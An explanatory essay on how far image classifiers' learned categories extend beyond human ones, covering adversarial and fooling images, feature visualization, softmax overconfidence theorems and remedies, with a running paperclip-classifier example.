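# Adversarial examples and feature visualization as evidence about the breadth of learned concepts

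## What it means for a learned concept to be broad

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and scores each category on a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers set the weights by training the network on labelled examples, without writing any rule for what a cat or a chair looks like. After enough training, the network sorts new photographs well, but it also gives high scores to many pictures that no person would put in the category. Much of what researchers know about those pictures comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs prepared to make a network answer wrongly, and from feature visualization, which uses optimization to make an input that strongly activates a chosen part of a network. Both are evidence about the breadth of a learned concept, meaning how far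 the network's category extends beyond the instances people would recognise.

Suppose an office supply maker needs a network that scores images for "paperclip". The firm collects photographs, pays people to label each one as a paperclip, a staple, a key and so on, and trains the network until it correctly labels nearly all of a new batch. For the firm's purposes, the network now has the concept. But the firm has tested the network only on the kind of photographs it collected, which are a tiny fraction of all possible images.

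### From pixels to a score

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the sums, such as replacing negative ones with zero. Near the end there remains a shorter list of numbers, the features, and the last layer computes one weighted sum of the features for each class. That sum is the logit of the class. It can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the $K$ classes into probabilities:

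$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax outputs are all positive and add up to one, and a larger logit gives a larger probability, as the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) notes. If an image gets logits of 5 for paperclip, 2 for staple and 1 for key, and there are no other classes, the softmax probability for paperclip is about 94%.

Either the logit or the probability can serve as the score, but they behave differently. Raising the paperclip logit from 5 to 10 raises the probability to about 99.95%. Leaving it at 5 and lowering the other two logits to −3 and −4 gives exactly the same probability, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A probability near one may therefore reflect a lot of evidence for a paperclip, or merely very little for anything else. If the list of classes has no entry for "none of these", the probabilities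 of the listed classes must still add up to one, even for a picture of television static. They may be spread evenly over the classes or concentrated on one, and the softmax formula alone doesn't determine which.

Training relies on gradients. For each labelled photograph the computer works out how the error would change if each weight moved a little, and then it moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error. The same calculus works on the pixels. Hold the weights fixed, work out how the paperclip score would change if each pixel got a little brighter or darker, and move all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the score:

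$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \nabla_x z_{\text{paperclip}}(x)$$

Here $x$ is the image and $\eta$ is the step size. Repeating this step a few hundred times produces an image with a high score. This procedure is called gradient ascent on the input, and most searches for strange high-scoring images use it.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied it to a network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They started from a blank image and searched for the image $I$ that maximizes $S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2$, where $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$ and the subtracted term penalizes extreme pixel values. They maximized the logit rather than the probability because, as the paperclip arithmetic illustrates, a search can raise the probability of one class by lowering the logits of all the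 others. When they tried maximizing the probability, the images were visually weaker. The search only finds a local optimum, an image that no small step improves, so the image it returns may not be the highest-scoring one.

### Where the network's category and the human one part

A learned category is the set of all possible inputs to which a model assigns a class probability above a chosen threshold, such as 50%, regardless of how a person would classify them. Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) define the region for a class this way in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*

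For the paperclip network, this set should be distinguished from two others. The first contains the natural instances, which are photographs of paperclips as they actually turn up, on desks and in catalogues. The firm's training photographs are a sample of these. The second, larger set contains everything a person would call a paperclip on seeing it, including a paperclip as tall as a house, a pencil sketch of a paperclip, or a paperclip in a colour that no manufacturer sells. Nobody has a list of this larger set, so the only way to find out whether an image belongs to it is to ask someone.

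Training ties a learned category such as "paperclip" to natural photographs of paperclips and of other objects, such as staples and keys, but constrains it fairly loosely on other images. The category can differ from human judgment in two ways. The network may include images that people exclude, most plainly fooling images, which people cannot recognise but the network confidently assigns to a familiar class. It may also exclude images that people include, as when someone alters a few pixel values in a photograph of a paperclip, too slightly for anyone to notice, and the paperclip score collapses. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes what a bird classifier has learned as a "squiggly alien set" of images that includes many obvious non-birds and excludes many obvious birds.

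A learned concept is too broad when the network accepts inputs that people reject. The same concept can also leave out inputs that people accept, and a network that fixes one fault may well keep the other. Precision, the share of what the network accepts that people also accept, measures the first fault. Recall, the share of what people accept that the network also accepts, measures the second. Researchers normally compute both on a test set of a few thousand items. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of human-model prediction difference on the Internet Scale of Data*, extend them to an entire input space, with people as the standard. They estimate $\rho(z)$, the number of possible inputs that receive each score $z$. Then they have people rate a sample of inputs at each score from 0 to 1, and take the average rating $r(z)$. Precision at a given threshold is the average of $r(z)$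 over all the scores that pass it, with each score weighted by $\rho(z)$. Scores that more inputs receive therefore count for more. If a thousand accepted inputs have an average rating of 0.9 and a million other accepted inputs have an average rating of 0.1, precision is only about 10%.

The method can estimate recall only up to an unknown constant, because nobody knows how many inputs people would accept in total. On a toy problem with 100 million possible inputs, few enough to check one by one, the estimates closely matched the full count. For real models, the method multiplies a few dozen human ratings per level by enormous estimated counts, so its results depend critically on the accuracy of those counts.

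### How to measure the surplus

The question of how broad the paperclip category is has three reasonable but very different answers, and much confusion comes from switching between them.

One way to measure a concept's breadth is by the share of all possible images that the network accepts. With 256 levels for each colour value, there are $256^{150{,}528}$ possible images of the size above, a number with more than 362,000 digits. Almost all of them look like static, so this measure depends mostly on how the network classifies static. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*, studied a small network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. They used a sampling method from statistical physics to estimate how many of all possible images get each logit. The great majority had logits around −55, far on the "zero" side, while real test digits had logits between −20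 and 12. By this measure, the network's category of zeros contains nearly all possible images, leaving almost none for ones. They inspected hundreds of the sampled images, some with logits as high as those of real digits, and found no recognisable digits.

The direction of the finding seems safe enough, but the numbers deserve some suspicion. Liu and colleagues estimate that images with a logit of −20 are rarer than those at the peak by a factor of $e^{2000}$, and images with a logit of 18 by a factor of $e^{5500}$. The second figure cannot be right, since only $256^{784}$, or about $e^{4347}$, images of that size exist. Their sampler matched an exhaustive count on images of 5 by 5 black or white pixels, but they have no proof that it converges, and their run on a larger network had not converged. They also call all the results specific to the models they trained.

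In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) shrank handwritten digits to 9 by 9 black or white pixels, which leaves $2^{81}$ possible images. They drew roughly 100 million of those at random and looked at the five that their network classified most confidently as each digit. The images were noisy, but all of them had features that resembled the training digits. The researchers explain that the layers act as a filter, so the network responds strongly only to the patterns that separated the classes in training. This is some evidence against the idea that networks are arbitrarily confident about static. The evidence is limited, because they sampled only about one in every 20 quadrillion possible images, and they make no claim about inputs constructed to fool a network.

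A second answer is to count only images that occur naturally, as test accuracy does. The zero-and-one network does very well on this measure, labelling 97.8% of its test digits correctly. This does not contradict the earlier result for the same network. Natural breadth depends, however, on where the images come from. The paperclip network may make almost no mistakes on the firm's packing line but accept half the wire earrings in a jewellery catalogue as paperclips.

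The remaining answer concerns which wrongly accepted images a search can find, given its starting point, its budget and the changes it may make. Drawing images at random is a poor guide to this, as an experiment by Fort and colleagues shows. They used a network with over 90% test accuracy on small colour photographs, each made up of 3,072 numbers and belonging to one of ten classes. They started from a training photograph, chose a target class other than its own, and let the optimizer change the image only along $d$ random directions in image space. Then they raised $d$ until the search could reliably reach a 50% probability for the target class.

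In three dimensions, a randomly placed line usually hits an endless flat sheet, because their dimensions, one and two, add up to three. Two random lines usually miss each other, because their dimensions add up to only two. By the same reasoning, if a random slice of $d$ dimensions reliably hits the region of confident images, that region must have an effective dimension of at least about $3{,}072 - d$. An optimizer confined to a few dozen random directions could usually reach the region for each class, so every class region had more than 3,000 effective dimensions out of 3,072.

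A category can be extremely rare among possible images and still be easy to reach, because the space of images has so many dimensions. A cube with sides half as long as those of the whole space extends halfway across it in each of 3,072 directions, yet fills only one part in $2^{3072}$ of the volume. A random draw will almost certainly miss the cube, but a search that follows a gradient can still reach it.

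A large region does not by itself show that a network is bad. Fort and colleagues found that the region's dimension increased with more training data and wider networks, was higher in networks that were more robust to noise and blur, and decreased when they trained on shuffled labels, from which a network can learn nothing general. Some of that breadth must be desirable, because a network that recognises paperclips in any light and against any background has to accept a great many images. Their measurement involves no human judges, so it cannot separate the images people would accept from those they would reject.

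### Belonging, typicality and the highest score

People can use a classifier's score to judge whether an image belongs to a class, what a typical member looks like, or which image scores highest. Training prepares a classifier for the first task, but people often treat its classifications as evidence about the other two.

Psychologists have long distinguished belonging to a category from being typical of it. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) describes how Eleanor Rosch showed in the 1970s that people regard some members of a category as better examples than others. A member can be common without being very typical in her sense. Chickens are common birds, but people do not rate them as very typical, because they lack several properties that most birds share.

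For a classifier the gap has a simple mathematical form. *The Role of Typicality in Object Classification* (2016) treats the typicality of an image $X$ in a category $C$ as $P(X \mid C)$, the probability of meeting that image among members of the category, and points out that standard image networks learn boundaries between categories instead. What they estimate is closer to $P(C \mid X)$, and Bayes' rule connects the two:

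$$P(C \mid X) = \frac{P(X \mid C)\,P(C)}{P(X)}$$

An image $X$ can have a $P(C \mid X)$ close to one and a $P(X \mid C)$ close to zero. If $C$ is the class of paperclips, such an image would be very rare among paperclips but even rarer among staples and keys. To get a high $P(C \mid X)$, it needs only the features that distinguish paperclips from the other classes, perhaps a certain double bend in a wire, and not the rest of the object. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) makes the same point about its fooling images, which needed only features that distinguish a class from others, not all the features typical of it.

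The highest-scoring input can be a typical one in some settings. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) describes how networks learn categories of objects. Each object has a position along an internal axis that corresponds to a distinction between categories, and the objects at the extremes are the most typical members. But this ranking covers only objects the network has learned about. If the paperclip network picks the best image from the firm's catalogue, the winner will probably be a very ordinary paperclip, but the result no longer applies if the network can pick from all possible images.

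Language models show the same split, so it is not limited to images. A language model assigns a probability to any string of text, but the most probable strings are not good sentences. When Liu and colleagues sampled texts of 25 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the most probable strings repeated the same words over and over, and the improbable ones were hard to understand. Readable text lay in between, so the researchers restricted their human ratings to a middle band. The high precision they report for these short texts therefore excludes the most probable strings.

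The highest possible scores hardly matter for a program that sorts photographs, because its inputs come from the world and few of them are extreme. A system that pursues a goal instead scores the expected results of many possible actions and carries out the one that scores highest. The score becomes an optimization target, so what matters is which of all the results within the system's reach gets the top score. If the firm told such a system to produce whatever the paperclip network rates highest, the network's accuracy on catalogue photographs would be weak evidence about what the system would make. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* warns that a function that is almost always right on natural inputs is not safe for guiding an enormous search through unnatural ones. People dispute whether a future AI's goals would fail in this way, and much of the dispute is about how hard such a system would search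 and which options it would search through.

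## What theory says about inputs far from the training data

A low training error does not by itself limit what a network does far from the training data, because that error depends only on the network's outputs for the labelled photographs. Two networks with the same outputs for those photographs have the same training error, however much their outputs differ for static, cartoons or X-ray scans. Which of the two training produces depends on the architecture and the training procedure. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that, for some networks and training sets, the weight settings with the lowest possible training error include some that give arbitrarily large outputs on other inputs.

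A network produces an output even for inputs far from its training data. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains how networks whose function consists of flat pieces joined together do this. No examples beyond the edge of the data cause the function to bend further, so the outermost pieces extend indefinitely. When Ziomek and colleagues trained small networks on points from a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola, the standard networks continued whatever trend they had at the edge of the data.

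### Dividing all of image space among a few classes

An image classifier is normally a discriminative model, which learns only $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a label $y$ given the input $x$. These probabilities add up to one even for an image of static, so every point in image space falls in some class's region. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a class's region may be much larger than the area its training examples occupy. An image deep inside that region, far from any boundary, can get a high confidence (the largest softmax probability) even if it is far from any natural image of the class.

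For example, suppose the office supply firm's classifier sorts paperclips from staples by length alone, and training sets the logit gap in favour of "paperclip" to 0.3 × (length in millimetres − 20). A 30 mm object has a gap of 3, so the classifier gives it a 95% probability of being a paperclip. A three-metre curtain rail has a gap of 894, which gives a probability of almost exactly 100%. This is a defensible answer to which of the two classes is more likely, but it is useless as a measure of how much the rail resembles a paperclip, because softmax only compares the classes with each other.

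A generative model also represents $p(x)$, the probability of the input itself. It could discount the classification of the curtain rail, since objects of that length are very rare among paperclips and staples. Nguyen and colleagues suggested this in 2014 but could not test it on ImageNet, because the generative models of the time did not scale to images like these.

*Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) cites findings that several powerful kinds of generative model also assign high likelihoods to inputs far from their training data. A learned $p(x)$ must add up to one over all inputs, a constraint that $p(y \mid x)$ lacks, but it can still be high far from the training data. Being generative doesn't protect a model against small changes to its inputs either. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy,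 2014) describes a generative model that misclassified only 0.88% of handwritten digits, but misclassified 97.5% after the researchers altered each pixel by a quarter of its range in the most damaging direction.

### The linear argument

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute failures on both slightly altered images and meaningless ones to the near-linearity of the networks. Engineers build networks from nearly linear parts because such networks are easy to train, but the output of a linear function with very many inputs is easy to change by a large amount.

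Take a logit that is just a weighted sum of the pixel values, $w \cdot x$. Raise every value by a small amount $\epsilon$ where its weight is positive, and lower it by $\epsilon$ where its weight is negative. Every one of the $n$ values now contributes in the same direction. If $m$ is the mean absolute weight, the logit rises by

$$\epsilon \, m \, n$$

A 224 by 224 color image has 150,528 values. If their weights have a mean absolute value of 0.01, changing each value by 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale, in the direction that raises the logit increases it by about 5.9. If the other logits stay the same, this multiplies the odds of the class by $e^{5.9}$, or about 365, which takes its probability from 10% to nearly 98%, though no one would see the difference in the image. If the weights are all of equal size, a random change of the same size, up or down at each value, would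 typically shift the logit by only about 0.015, because the contributions almost cancel.

The same linearity also gives extreme outputs for inputs that start far from the data. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 samples of random noise to several digit classifiers and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 50%. A deep network made of linear pieces erred on 98.35% of the samples, with an average confidence of 92.8% on its errors. A plain linear classifier erred on 59.8%, so these errors don't require depth. The deep network's errors were spread very unevenly across the digits, with 45.3% classified as fives and none as eights. By this measure, some learned categories are far broader than others in the same network.

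The noise came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one, while digit pixels run from 0 to 1, so about two thirds of the noise values were outside the valid range. That alone makes the result hard to compare with the milder one from Pearce and colleagues, who sampled only valid black or white pixels.

The argument also assumes that an image and its altered copy lie on the same linear piece of the network. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie on different pieces, and that the path between them crosses more pieces than a path in a random direction does. This refutes the argument as a literal description of deep networks, but its arithmetic may still hold. Neighbouring pieces can have similar slopes, so the function may still climb steadily across many of them.

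Goodfellow and colleagues compared these networks with radial basis function (RBF) networks, whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored point. An RBF network made no errors on the noise, but it generalizes poorly because its units tolerate very little variation in the things they are meant to recognize. The researchers describe a choice between recall and precision. Linear units respond to everything in a certain direction, including much that they shouldn't, while RBF units respond to almost nothing unfamiliar. They also tried to train deeper networks to be similarly selective, but every network selective enough to resist perturbations had a high error on its own training set.

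### Confidence far out in a ReLU network

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, turned the general idea into a theorem. It concerns ReLU networks, those whose units replace negative sums with zero. Take almost any input $x$ and multiply all its values by a growing factor $\alpha$. Then the softmax probability $p_k$ of some class $k$ tends to one:

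$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} p_k(\alpha x) = 1$$

The proof uses the fact that each unit is either on or off, and that for any fixed pattern the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. There are finitely many patterns, so the input space splits into finitely many flat-sided regions. These regions are convex, so a straight ray that leaves one cannot return to it. The ray from the origin through $x$ therefore changes region a finite number of times and then stays in the last one. In that region, the logit of each class $r$ at the point $\alpha x$ is $\alpha \, (v_r \cdot x) + a_r$, where $v_r$ and $a_r$ are fixed. As $\alpha$ grows, the logit of the class with the largest $v_r \cdot x$ exceeds the others by a linearly growing margin, so its softmax probability approaches 1. The theorem requires that no two classes have identical $v_r$ in a region. Hein and colleagues find it hard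 to imagine a normally trained network that violates this condition, unless its output is constant.

With two classes and no constant terms, a logit gap of 0.5 gives the leading class a probability of 62%. Multiplying the input by ten raises the gap to 5 and the probability to 99.3%, even though the input has the same pattern at ten times the intensity and resembles neither class more than before. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence that divides all the logits by a constant before the softmax, does not solve this. If the constant is ten, the input only has to go about ten times further to reach the same confidence.

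### Pixels have limits

Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values are limited to the range from 0 to 1. It therefore does not prove that fooling images exist.

The limit on pixel values does less to prevent extreme scores than it might seem, because an image has so many pixels. In the purely linear example above, changing each value in a uniform mid-grey image to its minimum or maximum, whichever raises the logit, produces a total rise of half of 0.01 times 150,528, or about 753. A real network won't stay linear over that distance, but the range of valid images is evidently large enough to allow extreme scores if the network is even roughly linear across it.

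Hein and colleagues tested whether trained networks reach high confidence inside the box. They scaled up random noise images until the network's confidence in each reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor was 8.1 for networks trained on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and only 1.5 for those trained on handwritten digits. The researchers then cut every value above 1 back to 1, which restores a valid image. On each of the four datasets they tried, more than 98% of these images still got over 95% confidence. After the cut, a typical image scaled by 8.1 has nearly nine tenths of its values at the maximum, so it is mostly bright with dark specks.

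Average confidence was more moderate on smoothed noise without scaling, at 46% for the digit network and 82.5% for the CIFAR-10 network. But when the researchers searched near each noise image for the one that produced the highest confidence, changing each pixel value by up to 0.3, the average rose to 100%, after rounding, for both networks.

### Networks built to be unsure

Hein and colleagues first tried to fix the problem by adding noise images to the training data and penalizing high confidence on them. The CIFAR-10 network then gave the lowest possible confidence, 10%, on fresh noise, but searching nearby images still raised it to 98.5%. When they instead penalized the highest-confidence image near each noise image, the search reached only 11.2% on average, and test error did not get worse. Yet the theorem still held for the new network. Noise again reached 99.9% confidence when scaled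 up, although the median scaling factor rose from 8 to 45 and few of those inputs kept a high confidence once clipped to valid pixel values. Average confidence on photographs from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with different classes, was 76.4% both before and after the change.

Meinke and Hein changed the architecture instead. Alongside the classifier they fit two simple density models, one to the training images ("in") and one to a broad sample of other images ("out"). Each is a sum of 100 bell curves. With $M$ classes and equal weight on the two models, the final probability of a class is

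$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x, \text{in})\, p(x \mid \text{in}) + \frac{1}{M}\, p(x \mid \text{out})}{p(x \mid \text{in}) + p(x \mid \text{out})}$$

Suppose there are ten classes and the classifier alone is 100% sure. If the "in" density at $x$ is a hundred times the "out" density, the combined confidence is about 99%. If the "in" density is a hundredth of the "out" density, the combined confidence is about 11%. Meinke and Hein force the "out" curves to be wider than the "in" curves, so the "out" density always dominates far from the data and the confidence in every class tends to $1/M$. The network therefore provably behaves as desired far from the data. The formula also gives an upper limit on confidence throughout a ball around a given point, which no amount of testing could provide.

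The method reduces accuracy only slightly on easy tasks, with test error on CIFAR-10 rising from 5.6% to 5.8%. The increase on CIFAR-100 was more serious, from 23.3% to 25.9%. The method also needs a collection of "out" images, for which the researchers used 80 million small pictures from the web. Its main weakness is that the guarantee covers inputs that are easy to tell from photographs anyway. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, concede that sums of bell curves are too crude to give any guarantee close to the data on complex images.

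Guarantees nearer the training data exist, but they are weaker or reduce accuracy. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) reports certificates of low confidence around unrelated images with almost no loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, but Meinke and colleagues put that method's accuracy at 91%, against 95% for an ordinary network. Their own design keeps the 95% by adding a small separate network that only distinguishes in-distribution from out-of-distribution images. With unaltered images, it gives a CIFAR-10 test photograph higher confidence than a photograph of a house number 98.3% of the time. If an adversary may alter the house-number photographs by up to 1% of the pixel range, the method guarantees only 53.3%. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, the guaranteed figure is under 20%.

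Another group of methods keeps the ReLU network but treats its weights as uncertain. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved that averaging predictions over a Gaussian distribution of plausible weights, even in the last layer alone, stops confidence from growing towards one. Later that year, in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, the same researchers noted that such networks can still be too confident far from the training data. The variance of the output grows with the square of the distance, so its standard deviation grows at the same rate as the logits, and the ratio of the logits to the standard deviation levels off instead of falling to zero. Their extension makes the variance grow with the cube of the distance, so the standard deviation grows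 faster than the logits and the class probabilities approach equality.

### Bounded outputs and distance in feature space

More recent theory has looked at network components that the ReLU theorem leaves out, such as layer normalization. This widely used step shifts and rescales the numbers in a layer so that they always have the same mean and spread. It largely undoes any multiplication of the input, which the theorem's construction relies on. Ziomek and colleagues prove that in infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, a single layer normalization step anywhere keeps the expected output bounded for all inputs, whereas networks without one can have unbounded outputs.

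That removes the runaway growth, but the result has limited implications for classifiers. The proof covers networks trained to predict a number, and it averages over random starting weights. The bound contains the number of training examples as a factor, so it can be very large. A bounded logit gap can also still mean near certainty, since a gap of 10 between two classes already gives 99.995%. Ziomek and colleagues state that a stable output far from the data is not necessarily correct.

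Kang and colleagues observed in 2023 that, in very high-dimensional input spaces, trained networks' outputs on unfamiliar inputs tend to drift towards the single constant output that would minimize the training error. For a classifier with equally common classes, that constant is the same probability for each class, so unfamiliar inputs would tend to get low confidence. The ReLU theorem describes the opposite behavior, but the two are compatible because the theorem is about what happens eventually along a ray. Since low confidence is only a tendency, a deliberate search may still find unfamiliar inputs that get high confidence.

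In *Pointwise confidence estimation in the non-linear $\ell^2$-regularized least squares*, Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025) derive an error margin for each prediction of a model trained to predict numbers. The margin becomes very large when the input is far from the training data, with distance measured in the model's own feature space. This is probably a better measure than distance in pixels, since shifting a photograph by a few pixels changes most of its pixel values but hardly changes its content. But it relies on the features of the same model whose predictions are in question. If an image of static happened to produce nearly the same features as a training photograph of a paperclip, it would count as close to the training data.

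### Sketches and static

A pencil sketch of a paperclip may be as far from the firm's training photographs as a frame of static is. People accept the sketch as a paperclip and reject the static, but the theorems apply equally to both because they depend on scale and distance, not on human judgment. A remedy that makes a network's confidence provably low everywhere far from its training photographs will also make it low on sufficiently unusual paperclips, so it improves precision partly by reducing recall.

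The proofs also don't describe the inputs that get the high scores. The ReLU theorem shows that some class wins along almost every ray, but it doesn't identify the class or show what the image looks like. High-scoring inputs far from the training data could be patterns like those Nguyen and colleagues evolved, images with real regularities of photographs that people don't notice, or images of good paperclips that no one happened to photograph. To find out, someone has to produce the images and look at them.

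## Images evolved or optimized from scratch to fool a classifier

In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues searched for the images that two standard networks would score highest. They had hoped to recognise the results. The first network, LeNet, reads handwritten digits and got fewer than 1% of its test digits wrong. The second, AlexNet, sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its first guess was wrong 42.6% of the time, which was respectable then. No search started from a photograph of the target, so only the network's score guided the images towards any object.

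### Breeding pictures

Most of the searches used an evolutionary algorithm, which changes candidates at random and keeps whichever do best. It needs only the network's output probabilities, not its weights or gradients. The variant used, MAP-Elites, keeps the best image found so far for every class. At each step it copies one of these images at random, mutates the copy and runs it through the network. If the copy gets a higher probability for any class than that class's current best image, it replaces that image. The best image for one class can therefore descend from an image kept for another.

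The images that evolution produces depend on the encoding, which is how the program stores an image. The direct encoding stores each pixel value as a separate number and starts from random noise. The numbers mutate independently, so the images still look like static as they evolve.

The other encoding stores a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes the coordinates of a pixel and outputs its colour. Running it at every position draws the whole image. A very simple CPPN might compute

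$$\text{brightness}(x, y) = e^{-x^2} \sin(20y)$$

with $x$ and $y$ measured from the centre. The sine produces horizontal stripes, and the bell curve makes them fade equally towards the left and the right. If a mutation turns the 20 into a 40, the image gets twice as many stripes. The direct encoding would need thousands of coordinated mutations to do the same.

CPPNs can draw recognisable things. Visitors to the website Picbreeder chose CPPN images they liked as parents for the next generation, and over time bred pictures that they named after objects. AlexNet's top label for such a picture was often related to the name its breeder gave it. So if evolution against AlexNet produced only unrecognisable patterns, the encoding alone could not explain why.

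### Near-certainty about static

In fewer than 50 generations, every run against LeNet produced static images for all ten digits, each of which the network classified as the intended digit with 99.99% confidence. CPPN images fooled the network equally well and looked no more like digits, although the "ones" tended to have vertical bars and the "twos" a horizontal bar in the lower half.

AlexNet was harder to fool. With the direct encoding, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes had images above 99%. With CPPNs, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence on correctly classified real photographs is 86.7%, so a confidence threshold that rejected half of the evolved images would also reject about half of those photographs.

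The weak result for static came more from the search method than from the network. Nguyen and colleagues also ran gradient ascent on the pixels, starting from the average ImageNet image plus faint noise, and reached 99.99% confidence with images that were still mostly unrecognisable. Penalising extreme pixel values made the images easier to recognise and lowered the confidence slightly.

Evolution did badly at producing images that the network confidently classified as cats or dogs. ImageNet has far more classes for these animals than for cars, for example, and the researchers offer two explanations. The network may have learned dogs better because it was trained on more images of them. Alternatively, the softmax may keep confidence low, because an image that raises the score for a Japanese spaniel will probably also raise the score for a Blenheim spaniel, and the two classes then split the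 probability. If the second explanation is right, the network could have a very broad category of dogs in general and still give low confidence to every breed.

### Fox ears and red stitching

The CPPN images varied widely, and many contained features of their class. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, the "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues judged by eye that people would not name the objects unprompted, but found that the classifier's choice often made sense once they knew the label.

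Many of the images repeated one element. CPPNs tend to produce repetition anyway, so Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand to see whether they affected the network's confidence. Confidence fell slightly for many images, so the extra copies had counted as extra evidence. Simonyan and colleagues' optimized images had shown the same thing, with a fox's ears repeated across the picture. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than the global structure of objects, because a network that had learned the structure of a fox should give a lower score to a picture with many pairs of ears. The drops in confidence were small, so this evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive.

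Within a single run, related classes often ended up with similar images. One type of pattern scored highly for three kinds of lizard, and another for three kinds of small fluffy dog. A separate run produced quite different patterns for the same classes, so each class has several unrelated groups of fooling images.

### Other networks, and the same network retrained

If an image only exploits quirks of one network's weights, a second network should not give it the same label. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights. On ImageNet, the second network gave the same top label to 64.4% of the images evolved against the first, but both networks were at least 99% confident about only 6.1%. Agreement was lower between different architectures. AlexNet matched GoogLeNet's label on 20.7% of the images evolved against GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet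 matched AlexNet's label on 17.3% of those evolved against AlexNet. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would produce agreement on about 0.1%.

They also evolved images against three networks at once, using the average of the three confidences as the score. After 4,000 generations, 231 of the 1,000 classes had an image with an average confidence of at least 90%, which means every network gave it at least 70%. Two of the three networks were AlexNet and a close variant of it, so the test was easier than it would have been with three unrelated networks.

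Retraining the digit network with the fooling images as a new class did not stop new images from fooling it. The researchers repeated the cycle of evolving images and retraining until they had 15 successive networks, and by the end fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set. The networks' median confidence in newly evolved images dipped to between 70% and 80% in a couple of rounds, but it was 99.15% for the last network.

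On ImageNet, a single round of retraining with 9,000 fooling images lowered the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%, and accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed the same. The new class had to be about seven times as large as a normal one for this to work. The researchers suspect that CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits. To test what the network had learned, they showed it 70 recognisable Picbreeder images, and it put 45 of them in the fooling class. It had therefore learned to spot CPPN images in general, including pictures that a person would accept as the object. As with the provable remedies for overconfidence, some of the gain in precision came from a loss of recall.

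### The experiment repeated on newer classifiers

Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, reran both evolutionary methods on AlexNet and two later networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. ResNet-50 is a deeper network of the same general family as AlexNet. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and relates the patches to each other. They also tried a simple method that starts from a black image, sets one colour value of one random pixel to a random level, keeps the change if the target class's confidence goes up, and repeats this 50,000 times.

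The median confidence over the 1,000 ImageNet classes came out as follows, where a query is one image run through the network.

| Search | Queries per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN | 2,000 | 90.8% | 51.6% | 79.5% |
| CPPN | 50,000 | 99.2% | 81.8% | 92.4% |
| Direct encoding | 8,000 | 25.9% | 28.7% | 95.1% |
| Direct encoding | 50,000 | 99.9% | 79.5% | 99.5% |
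| Single pixels on black | 50,000 | 96.9% | 98.0% | 99.6% |

The AlexNet figures for the smaller budgets are close to the originals. With more queries and a larger population, the direct encoding went from 25.9% to 99.9%, so the modest result for static in 2014 was mostly due to a short search. The transformer is much more accurate than AlexNet, yet static fooled it far sooner. The single-pixel images are perhaps the strangest, because the search changed only 1% to 4% of the pixels on average and left the rest black.

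Gupta and colleagues also retrained their networks with a fooling class, but this helped much less than it had on ImageNet in 2014. The direct encoding's median on ResNet-50 fell from 79.5% to 2.6%, but the CPPN figure on AlexNet fell only from 90.8% to 84.0%, and the single-pixel method still exceeded 97% on all three networks when allowed up to 150,000 queries. The two results don't really conflict, because Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer, which left the features that the fooling images exploit unchanged, whereas Nguyen and colleagues had trained a whole new network.

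### One image for many captions

Image-text models such as CLIP score how well an image matches a caption, rather than choosing from a fixed list of classes. CLIP converts the image into one list of numbers and the caption into another. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. In practice, even a well-matched photograph and caption score only about 0.3.

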